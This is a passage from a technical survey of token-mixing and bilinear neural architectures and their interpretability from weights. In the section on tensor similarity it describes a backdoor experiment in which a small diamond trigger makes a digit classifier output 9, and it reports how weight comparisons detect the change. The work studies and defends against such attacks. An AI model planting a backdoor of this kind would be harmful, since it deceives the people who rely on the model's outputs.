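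Of the designs in this comparison, gMLP came closest to the transformers, and it did so by making its mixing coefficients depend on the input. Its results therefore don't support the claim that fixed mixing is good enough for language.

Mixer's effective coefficients also depend on the input, and even the proportions between sources can change, yet Mixer did worse than the purely linear gMLP. One possible reason is that, apart from normalisation, Mixer's coefficients for a channel depend only on that channel's values across the positions. gMLP's gate depends on all the channels of the receiving token, so the token's content can affect what it takes in. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because Mixer also had fewer and wider layers.

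Besides making token mixing depend on the input, the gMLP gate may help by letting the network compute products with fewer parameters. In *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) trained single-layer MLPs to compute simple functions of two inputs. For gating and dot products, the number of parameters the MLPs needed seemed to grow exponentially with input size, while the number a multiplicative layer needed grew quadratically. A useful control would multiply two signals within each token and then mix the tokens with a fixed matrix, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

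Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They added gates to the attention output of a 15-billion-parameter language model, and the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. When they compared multiplication and addition using the same activation function, perplexity was almost identical, at 5.822 and 5.821. They attribute the benefit of gating to the extra nonlinearity and to gate values that depend on the current token and are mostly near zero. Attention already made the mixing in that model depend on content, and multiplication had no advantage over addition until they changed the activation function. In gMLP, where nothing else in the mixing depended on content, multiplication had a large advantage. This fits the view that gMLP gained from input-dependent mixing, but the two models differ in too many other ways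 to settle it.

*Pretraining Without Attention* (2022) suggests that gates may restore some of the capacity for interaction that is lost when attention is removed. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) compared language models that use simplified forms of attention and concluded that computing attention from the specific input helps them generalise, even when other properties of attention are simplified.

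The ablation is older evidence from models of around 100 million parameters, but the gating unit is still in use. Ferdaus and colleagues put gMLP blocks into a small image classifier for drones and other devices with little memory. The classifier had 46% fewer parameters than the network it replaced and was more accurate on three sets of aerial images. In *STAMP* (2025), token mixers based on gMLP did better than transformer versions on all four datasets tested.

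### Adding a small attention head

gMLP had a weakness that couldn't be seen from its perplexity. At about 100 million parameters, it scored lower than BERT on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (80.9% against 83.3%), although it scored higher on SST-2, which tests whether a single sentence is positive or negative (92.3% against 91.3%). The difference on MNLI remained in models more than three times as large, even though gMLP's perplexity was by then slightly better than BERT's.

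Liu and colleagues suspected that the difficulty lay in matching words across the two sentences. They added the output of one small attention head to the gate in each block and called the hybrid aMLP. The head had 64 dimensions, compared with 768 for the 12 heads of a BERT layer. In a longer training run, the base-size models scored as follows on MNLI and on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test:

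| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MNLI accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 | 4.17 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| gMLP | 130 | 4.28 | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| aMLP | 109 | 3.95 | 85.9 | 80.9 |

Plots of the small heads' attention on MNLI examples showed that the heads mainly aligned the two sentences. A word in the second sentence may correspond to a word anywhere in the first, so the proportions between source positions have to change from one example to the next. The attached attention head can change these proportions, which a single gate cannot do.

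Size can also make up for the missing attention. A gMLP with 941 million parameters scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly above the 81.0 of a BERT with 336 million. For this kind of task, though, adding a little attention to gMLP worked better and took far fewer parameters. The resulting model, aMLP, reached 85.4 with 316 million.

### Generating the mixing matrix from the input

Jayakumar and colleagues treat a gate as a special case of a network that computes some of its own weights. A gate generates only a diagonal matrix, while a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) can generate a full one. Two all-MLP designs from 2022 go further than gMLP's gate by computing the mixing matrix itself from the input.

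DynaMixer does this for images. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *DynaMixer*, mix the patches of one row or one column at a time. They first reduce each patch to a very short vector $\hat{x}$, often with only one or two numbers, and join these vectors into one list. For each position i, a trained matrix $T^{(i)}$ turns the list into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$P_{i\cdot} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl([\hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_N]\,T^{(i)}\bigr)$$

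The network then computes PX. All the patches in the row affect the shares, so the input sets the proportions between sources, as in attention. But the scores are linear in the patches, while attention scores multiply one token by another. An analyst could read from $T^{(i)}$ how a given value at one position raises or lowers the score of any other position. That rule is simpler than attention's QK circuit, but it applies only to the one or two numbers each patch is reduced to.

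Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the same network with other kinds of mixing matrix. A fixed, trained matrix reached 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and DynaMixer's generated matrix reached 82.7%. A matrix generated as in the dense Synthesizer, where each row depends only on its own token, reached 81.4% even though that version had more parameters. In these tests, input dependence helped only when the shares depended on the other patches as well. The gain of 1.2 points is modest, which suggests that fixed mixing lowers performance less in image recognition than in language.

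HyperMixer brings the idea to language. Mai, Pannatier and colleagues (2022), in *HyperMixer*, keep the two-layer token-mixing MLP of MLP-Mixer but generate its weights. A small MLP turns each token, together with its position, into one row of a matrix H(X), and the mixing step is

$$H(X)\,\sigma\bigl(H(X)^{\top}X\bigr)$$

This version uses one generated matrix for both layers, which worked better than generating two. By the same reasoning as for Mixer, its effective mixing matrix for channel c is $H(X)\,D_c(X)\,H(X)^{\top}$. The coefficient between positions i and j is a weighted dot product of a vector computed from token i and one computed from token j, which closely resembles the dot product of a query and a key in attention. Unlike an attention matrix, this one is symmetric, so within each channel two tokens affect each other with equal coefficients. In place of a mixing matrix, the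 parameter file contains the small MLP that produces the rows of H.

Mai and colleagues tested HyperMixer's similarity to attention on sequences containing two triangles and two rectangles of different heights. The network had to replace each shape's height with the average for that type of shape, which required matching each shape with the other of its type. MLP-Mixer needed five to ten times as much training data as HyperMixer or attention to do equally well. They then measured how strongly each output depended on each input position. HyperMixer's pattern resembled attention's, and MLP-Mixer showed the same pattern more faintly.

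They also trained small models from scratch on language tasks, with these average accuracies over ten runs:

| Model | MNLI (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| Transformer | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| HyperMixer | 66.2 | 78.0 |

On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, gMLP did worse than Mixer, the reverse of their order in the 2021 ablation. These models had only 11 million parameters and no pretraining, and Mai and colleagues note that gMLP catches up with transformers as pretraining grows. To keep parameter counts equal, they also gave gMLP a mixing matrix for 100 positions and Mixer one for 250, which may have hurt gMLP on longer texts. The result is a reason not to rank architectures by how much their mixing depends on the input.

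To show that generating the weights matters, Mai and colleagues also tried a version of HyperMixer that copies one trained vector to every position. It reached 57.1% on MNLI and 65.9% on QNLI. But copying the vector makes all rows of the mixing matrix identical, so every position receives the same mixture. The drop may come from that restriction as much as from the loss of input dependence.

By the same measure, attention generates even more than HyperMixer does. In *HyperMLP*, Lu and Yang (2026) write an attention head as a two-layer MLP that processes the current token and takes both of its weight matrices, $W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}$ and $XW_VW_O$, from the text so far. They then add a further mixing step across positions to each layer, with the matrix

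$$D + A\,S(x)\,B^{\top}$$

D, A and B are trained, and S(x) is a diagonal gate computed from the current token x. The second term has the same form as Mixer's $W_2\,D_c(X)\,W_1$. In both, the input determines how strongly each stored pattern across positions is applied. With equal numbers of parameters, models with this gate consistently did better than strong softmax-attention models, so gating trained mixing patterns helped even in a network whose mixing already depended on the input.

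## Multiplicative interactions that can still be analysed from weights

Gates, generated mixing matrices and attention all multiply signals computed from the input, so their effective coefficients change from one input to the next. A layer that does this can still be analysed from its weights. The simplest such layer, the bilinear layer, multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other nonlinearity. Its weights completely describe what it does to every input.

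### The tensor of a bilinear layer

For an input vector x, a bilinear layer with the trained matrices L, R and P computes

$$y = P\,\bigl[(Lx) \odot (Rx)\bigr]$$

Many current transformers mix channels with a close relative of this layer, the gated linear unit, which applies an activation function to one of the two factors. Pearce and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that leaving out the activation function would make such layers easier to interpret.

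Hidden unit h multiplies $\sum_i L_{hi}x_i$ by $\sum_j R_{hj}x_j$. Multiplying out the brackets and adding up the hidden units gives

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_h P_{kh}\,L_{hi}\,R_{hj}$$

The numbers $B_{kij}$ form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. Each entry is the effect on output k of the product of inputs i and j, and it does not depend on the input values. The layer is still as input-dependent as a gate, because the sum can be grouped as $\sum_j \bigl(\sum_i B_{kij}x_i\bigr)x_j$, where the coefficient of $x_j$ is a linear function of the inputs. The weights fully specify this function.

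Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, only the sum of $B_{kij}$ and $B_{kji}$ affects the output, so an analyst can replace both with their average. This makes the table symmetric and makes layers easier to compare, because two layers with different L and R compute the same function whenever their averaged tables agree.

To find out what drives one particular output, such as the score for the digit 5, the analyst picks the direction u of that output and adds up the slices of the tensor with the weights $u_k$. The result is a symmetric matrix Q. Such a matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_r$, so

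$$u \cdot y = x^{\top}Q\,x = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(v_r \cdot x)^2$$

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the match and multiplies it by a constant. No term involves two patterns, so the analyst can study each pattern separately. The equation is exact, and keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to Q for that number of terms.

For example, a hidden unit that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ has a Q with ½ in both off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

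$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2$$

When only one input is active, the two squares are equal and cancel. When both are active with the same sign, the positive term is larger. Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggest a rule that requires both inputs to be active.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) derives the same tensor and points out that no such representation exists once one factor passes through a nonlinear activation. It also notes that with 4,096 channels, the tensor of a single layer has about 69 billion entries. In practice, an analyst therefore picks an output direction first and works with one matrix at a time.

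### Eigenvectors in trained networks

Pearce and colleagues trained a small network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten MNIST digits. The whole image enters as one vector, so the layer can multiply any pixel by any other. For each digit, they computed Q from the weights and drew the top eigenvectors as images. Most showed a stroke or a typical example of the digit. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different places, and the next two matched the bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues usually showed a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a 4 into a 9.

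Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter. When the researchers kept only a handful per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across networks trained from different random starting points. Their cosine similarity was 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size of the network, where 1 would mean identical.

The patterns looked less clean when the network was trained without random noise added to the images. The eigenvectors were then concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers used this pattern to build a mask by hand, without running the network or optimising anything, and the mask made the network misclassify images.

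They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network has to label an image "true" if it resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Others had already found this rule in the challenge's own network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, a single eigenvector stood out, and it showed the hidden picture. The negative also counts because a strong match and a strong mismatch give the same value when squared. The method can't be applied to the challenge's own network, which has an ordinary activation function.

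The language example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Its MLPs are bilinear, but its attention is not, so the analysis covers one MLP at a time. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in an MLP's input and output, then transformed the tensor so that each entry linked two input features to one output feature. One output feature activates after words such as "not" and "never", and it makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely.

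The feature's largest interactions were between features for negation and features that make words such as "bad" more likely. Neither kind had much effect without the other, so two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, almost the same pattern as for $x_1x_2$. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

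They say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their broader evidence comes from the same model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where an output feature was active, using one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. But the result depended on how long the autoencoder was trained. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The weights determine the interactions exactly, but the choice of features still comes from data and affects how simple the interactions look.

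Leaving out the activation function raises the loss only slightly. In the small story model, bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated unit common in current models. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the difference almost disappeared when both trained for the same amount of time. Tarasov and colleagues write that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, but another experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that it doesn't always. They gradually removed the activation function from a pretrained 1.1-billion-parameter model during a short period of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same further training but kept the activation.

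### The gating unit of gMLP without GELU and normalisation

The same algebra applies to gMLP's spatial gating unit if GELU and normalisation are removed. The derivation below is for this simplified unit, which nobody appears to have trained and analysed.

Split the matrix U, which expands each token's channels, into the half $U^{(1)}$ that produces $Z_1$ and the half $U^{(2)}$ that produces $Z_2$. Without GELU, both are linear in the input table X, and the output of channel c at position i is

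$$s_{ic} = \Bigl(\sum_k X_{ik}\,U^{(1)}_{kc}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j W_{ij}\sum_l X_{jl}\,U^{(2)}_{lc} + b_i\Bigr)$$

Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of input values. The product of channel k at the receiving position i and channel l at the source position j has the coefficient

$$W_{ij}\;U^{(1)}_{kc}\;U^{(2)}_{lc}$$

All three factors are parameters. W depends only on the two positions, and the other two depend only on the channels. The bias $b_i$ adds terms that are linear in token i.

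The matrix V then maps the gated channels back to the residual stream. Apart from the bias terms, output channel m at position i becomes

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\;x_i\,Q^{(m)}x_j^{\top}, \qquad Q^{(m)}_{kl} = \sum_c U^{(1)}_{kc}\,U^{(2)}_{lc}\,V_{cm}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are rows of X. For each output channel, one matrix describes how any two tokens interact, and W says how strongly the interaction counts for each pair of positions. In the earlier "river" and "bank" example, the interaction between the two words is 2 × 5 = 10. It contributes 4 when "river" comes first and 2 when it comes second, because the entries of W are 0.4 and 0.2.

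The separation also saves a lot of space. A stripped block with 128 tokens and 512 channels has about 2.2 trillion coefficients linking pairs of input values to outputs, but each is the product of one of 16,384 entries of W and one of 134 million entries of the channel tensor.

Unlike in an ordinary bilinear layer, swapping the channels k and l gives a different product when i and j are different positions, so the analyst can't average the two coefficients. They then decompose Q into singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. Each pair of singular vectors gives one direction to look for in the receiving token and one in the source token. This suits a rule such as "bank" taking in information from "river", where the two words have different roles.

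In the real gMLP, GELU acts on both halves before the multiplication, so the unit computes $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathrm{GELU}(x_i \cdot u_c)\,\mathrm{GELU}(x_j \cdot u'_c)$ plus the bias term, where $u_c$ and $u'_c$ are the columns of $U^{(1)}$ and $U^{(2)}$ for channel c. W still separates from the rest, so the positional part remains readable. But GELU prevents an exact expansion, as it does in ResMLP's channel MLPs, so the channel part doesn't reduce to a table of feature pairs. Normalisation is another obstacle because it involves a square root. Gradually removing the activation, as Pearce and colleagues did with their pretrained model, might bring a trained gMLP close to the stripped form, but how much accuracy it would lose is unknown.

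### Stacks of bilinear layers

A tensor network is a model built only from linear maps and multiplications. Stacking bilinear layers gives such a network. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial the network computes, so three layers can reach degree 8. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input keeps the lower-degree terms available, since multiplying a signal by 1 leaves it unchanged.

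A degree-8 polynomial in 256 variables can have more than 500 trillion terms, which is too many to write out. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network of this size without expanding the polynomial. Starting from the input, its algorithm rewrites each layer's tensor in terms of perpendicular directions of unit length and moves the remainder into the next layer. It then works backwards from the output to compute how much each direction contributes to the whole network's tensor. Finally, it deletes the directions that contribute least.

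They applied it to a three-layer network that recognises house-number digits in SVHN, a set of street photographs, with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the internal dimensions did not change accuracy, and removing about 90% lowered it slightly. Examining each layer separately would have missed this, because that method found between 83 and 229 important dimensions in each connection between layers, whereas the whole-network calculation found between 2 and 13.

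In the structure that remained, the first two bilinear layers were almost linear, because about 90% of their interaction strength came from products with the constant 1. Most of the multiplication between inputs took place in the last layer. The researchers could therefore treat the earlier layers as linear and trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like typical digits. This shortcut would not work for a network that used its full degree, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

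According to the paper's abstract, such networks match the accuracy of ordinary ones. In the paper's comparison, however, these networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. A purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy, so the multiplications are necessary even if there are few of them.

### Bilinear attention

Replacing the MLPs of a transformer still leaves softmax, the main obstacle to adding up attention's contributions one pair of tokens at a time. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with a second set of scores and multiplies the two:

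$$A_{ij} = (x_i\,G_1\,x_j^{\top})\,(x_i\,G_2\,x_j^{\top})$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ each come from their own query and key matrices. The network then uses A to mix the tokens' value vectors as usual. Each attention weight is a polynomial of degree 4 in the input, and multiplying it by a value vector raises the output's degree to 5.

The routes still depend on the content of both tokens, more strongly than in gMLP, but bilinear attention doesn't divide by a sum over the other positions. In the earlier example, a title such as "Aunt" got a smaller share of softmax attention as the text grew longer. If both of its scores are 3, bilinear attention gives it an attention weight of 9 in a text of any length. We can therefore compute its contribution from only the two tokens and the model's weights.

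*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) tests whether language models can do without softmax. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention, and compared how much training each needed to reach the same loss. The model with both bilinear parts needed about 4% more batches of data. Changing the MLPs made almost no difference, so nearly all of the increase came from changing the attention.

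Riggs's own estimate is less precise, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. The bilinear version has twice as many query and key matrices, which adds about 10% to the parameters. Softmax ran faster because optimised code exists for it, but Riggs treated both as equally fast per step. In smaller models the bilinear versions did much worse. He doesn't take this as evidence that they improve with scale, since the training settings he started from had been tuned for small models with softmax. Bilinear attention also limits how many rows of the mixing matrix can be linearly independent, depending on the size of the head. With softmax, all the rows can be independent however long the text is.

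### Comparing networks through their weights

If the weights determine every coefficient of a network, they should also show whether two networks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turned this into a measure called tensor similarity. It is the cosine similarity between the outputs of two networks, averaged over all inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The average can be calculated without drawing any inputs. For two bilinear layers with one output each and the symmetric matrices Q and S, it comes from the formula

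$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x^{\top}Qx)(x^{\top}Sx)\bigr] = 2\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}S_{ij} + \Bigl(\sum_i Q_{ii}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i S_{ii}\Bigr)$$

Dividing by the corresponding sizes for Q and S gives a number between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if one layer's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. Reordering the hidden units changes the weight matrices but not this number.

Their main test was a backdoor. They continued training a network with one bilinear layer on SVHN images, 10% of which now carried a small black diamond and the label 9. Afterwards, the network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. They then compared checkpoints saved before and after the attack. Each score in the table is the average similarity within the two periods minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means the measure separates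 the periods more clearly.

| What is compared | Score | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Ordinary test images |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 | Weights |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 | Weights |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 | Weights and the target digit |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 | The trigger |

Tensor similarity detected a change that barely showed on clean images, and catching such changes is one attraction of analysing weights. But it compares networks, so someone without an earlier checkpoint can't use it this way. It also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The figure for the digit 9 assumes that the analyst already suspects that digit. The online post about *When Are Two Networks the Same?* acknowledges this, but argues that the changed weights could be traced to the digit,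 and mentions that the digit 4 was also affected.

In another test, the researchers taught a network the digits one after another, then left 9 out of the training images and later put it back. When they removed 9, the part of the tensor for that digit became similar to its state before the network first learned it. Comparing outputs or weight matrices showed this much less clearly.

They also trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and no MLPs on about four billion tokens of text, saving 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity divided the training into several distinct periods, during which the model's predictions of common word sequences were still changing. Other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. According to the post, nobody has yet looked into what changed between these periods. The model is tiny, with 2.9 million parameters, and without a known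 answer to compare against, it's hard to tell whether the periods matter for its behaviour on real text. Normally distributed inputs don't resemble sentences, and a reader of the post worried that most of the measured difference might come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that the measure can also use the statistics of a chosen dataset.

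For deep networks, averaging over every order of the inputs would require the full tensor, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average only within each layer. This can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, one two-layer network might compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ and multiply them, while another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ and multiplies those. Both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but the layer-by-layer formula in the paper's appendix gives them a similarity of 0. The problem may be small for checkpoints from a single training run, which probably group their multiplications in similar ways, and the post describes the calculation as a very tight approximation. But for networks trained separately, a low similarity doesn't prove that they compute different functions.

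### A tensor for each input

The word "tensor" also appears in a method for ordinary transformers that works quite differently. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer, softmax and all, as one linear operator:

$$\mathrm{vec}(F(X)) = T_X\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$$

F is the transformer, vec(X) is again the stacked table, and $T_X$ is a matrix that depends on X. To compute $T_X$, they run the model on a text, keep the attention pattern and the standard deviations from that run, and replace each activation function with multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. Every part is then linear, and they multiply the parts together. Replacing the activation function in the same way turned MLP-Mixer's GELU into the diagonal matrix $D_c(X)$.

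$T_X$ contains the influence of every input channel at every token on every output channel at every token. For the base-size BERT and a text of 128 tokens, this is about 9.7 billion numbers, so the researchers usually condense it into one number for each pair of tokens. To test these condensed numbers, they masked the most influential tokens first and measured how much the model's final hidden state changed. In BERT, their ranking scored 0.158, while rankings based on attention patterns scored below 0.09. The advantage was less clear for models that predict the next word.

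This makes TensorLens a form of activation-based analysis. The tensor of a bilinear layer holds for every input, while $T_X$ holds for X and has to be computed again for the next text. Atad and colleagues give a bound on the error when the input changes by a small amount ε:

$$\|T_X(X+\varepsilon) - F(X+\varepsilon)\| \le \|T_X\|\,\|\varepsilon\| + \|F(X+\varepsilon) - F(X)\|$$

The last term is the change in the transformer's own output, which can't be determined from $T_X$. If a small edit flips the model's answer, $T_X$ can miss the change completely without violating the bound. Averaging extends the method a little. With three examples of a relation, such as which profession works in which place, the averaged operator often predicted a one-billion-parameter model's answers for new examples. It outperformed an earlier linear method on most relations, though both were close to guessing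 on some.

Any network can be written as an input-dependent linear operator in this way, so doing so doesn't show how readable its weights are. In a bilinear layer, the operator's coefficients are linear functions of the input, with constants that come from the weights. In a transformer with softmax and GELU, they are complicated functions of the input, which the method evaluates at one input.

### Objections from depth, density and normalisation

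The most serious difficulty for tensor networks is the number of terms. A layer with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP can multiply the polynomial degree by ten, so 12 such layers can reach degree 10¹², ignoring normalisation. In the comments on his post, Riggs discusses an unpublished attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to break ordinary networks into terms of different degrees. He expects this approach to fail for tensor networks too, because the number of terms grows exponentially. Exact coefficients help only if a method can avoid listing them, as the algorithm of Dooms and colleagues does.

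That algorithm reduces the number of directions an analyst has to consider, but according to a reply under the post on tensor similarity, each remaining direction still tends to connect to most of those in the next layer. This makes it hard to describe later features in terms of earlier ones. One reason is that the method produces perpendicular directions, and meaningful features need not be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues mention the same limitation for eigenvectors.

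Normalisation is another gap. Riggs normalises the queries and keys in his models, so he says a small part of each model is not a tensor network. Dooms and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing by one average value, which they merged into the weights after training. In their small transformer, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divided the whole sequence once, just before the output, by a scale taken from the first token. It is not known whether such substitutes are enough to train very large models.

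Most of the demonstrations are also small. The networks that researchers have analysed in depth recognise digits or write children's stories, while the 500-million-parameter models show only that bilinear attention trains well. Riggs estimates that four or five people work on this full time, which may partly explain why so little work exists. Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensor methods in language models.

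### Polynomial and non-polynomial models

These results suggest another way to sort architectures, by whether the whole calculation is a polynomial in the input. Its coefficients then follow from the weights, even if there are too many to list. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Polynomial | Not polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing | ResMLP's mixing steps on their own | The full ResMLP, because of GELU in its channel MLPs |
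| Input-dependent mixing | Bilinear attention; gMLP's gating unit without GELU and normalisation | Softmax attention; MLP-Mixer; gMLP |

The columns predict where an exact calculation from the weights has to stop better than the rows do. The calculation stops at every channel MLP of a ResMLP, even though the model's token mixing is fixed, but it continues through bilinear attention, where the mixing changes with every input. Input dependence therefore does not by itself prevent weight-based analysis.

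A polynomial network can still be hard to understand. A polynomial of degree 10¹² is no easier to read than a GELU, and researchers have learned a good deal from the weights of softmax attention, which isn't polynomial, by studying the scores before the softmax. A model's column shows whether it has polynomial coefficients, but the analyst still has to find a short description of them.

Fixed mixing can help with that. Suppose a ResMLP had bilinear channel layers, and let M stand for the whole mixing step, including the residual connection, with the channel scales merged into the next layer. An output at position i would then contain the terms

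$$\sum_{j,j'} M_{ij}\,M_{ij'}\;x_j\,Q\,x_{j'}^{\top}$$

Positions enter only through two stored numbers, and channels only through Q. Each layer would double the degree instead of multiplying it by ten, so 12 layers would reach degree 4,096. A polynomial of that degree is still far too large to write out, but each layer would combine only two tokens' features at a time, whereas bilinear attention followed by a bilinear MLP combines up to ten. Nobody appears to have trained such a network and a bilinear transformer on the same task to see which is easier to explain.

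## A test case: modular addition with fixed and with learned attention

A direct comparison of the two kinds of mixing requires a task that both kinds of network can learn and on which researchers have reverse-engineered both. Modular addition comes closest. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, usually a prime. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

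Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small one-layer transformers on this task with p = 59, which allows 3,481 possible inputs. Some had ordinary learned attention. Others had constant attention, in which every entry of the mixing matrix is 1. The answer comes from the second token, whose vector changes under constant attention as follows:

$$x_b \;\to\; x_b + (x_a + x_b)\,W, \qquad W = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_V W_O$$

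These networks have no layer normalisation, so the mixing is strictly fixed. The step only adds two vectors and multiplies the sum by a constant matrix.

### The Clock and Pizza algorithms

In the models that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the trained embeddings place the numbers around a circle. The number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. A model usually has several such circles, each with a different k.

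The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier in a transformer with learned attention, adds the two angles using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Each term multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies a copied vector by a weight that it computes from the input. The score for each candidate answer c is then cos w(a+b−c), which is largest when c is correct.

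Constant attention can only add. The Pizza algorithm therefore starts from the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The midpoint's direction contains half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double it. The resulting score is

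$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the numbers 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 120°, which is the position of 4. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies at 60°, and doubles that angle to get 120°. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on the clock. They lie at 300° and 180°, and their midpoint is at 240°, on the opposite side of the centre from the first. Doubling 240° gives 480°, which is the same position as 120°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

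Doubling an angle requires a nonlinearity, but absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At 60°, this approximation gives −0.37 instead of −0.5. An MLP can build each absolute value from two ReLU units, though trained networks use many more terms. Zhong and colleagues wrote out the weights of a related network that adds the two embeddings and has no attention. For a single circle, the combined output of 44 hidden units closely matched a cosine of the doubled angle.

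The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums apart. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

### Telling the algorithms apart

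Zhong and colleagues devised two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's, and equals 100% if the responses are always identical. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and can reach 1 when it doesn't. They also tested how well each model worked with only its three main circles.

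| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the constant-attention model was reduced to just one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The first measure is weaker evidence than it appears. Apart from the residual connection, a constant-attention network receives a and b only through the sum of their vectors, so its architecture makes it respond to both in nearly the same way. Distance irrelevance is better evidence about the algorithm.

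To find out what learned attention contributes, the researchers trained networks with a mixture of both kinds. If A is the learned attention pattern and J is the matrix of ones, the mixing matrix is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)J$$

where α, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. Among networks of the same width, low rates led to Pizza and high rates to Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate. The researchers' explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number.

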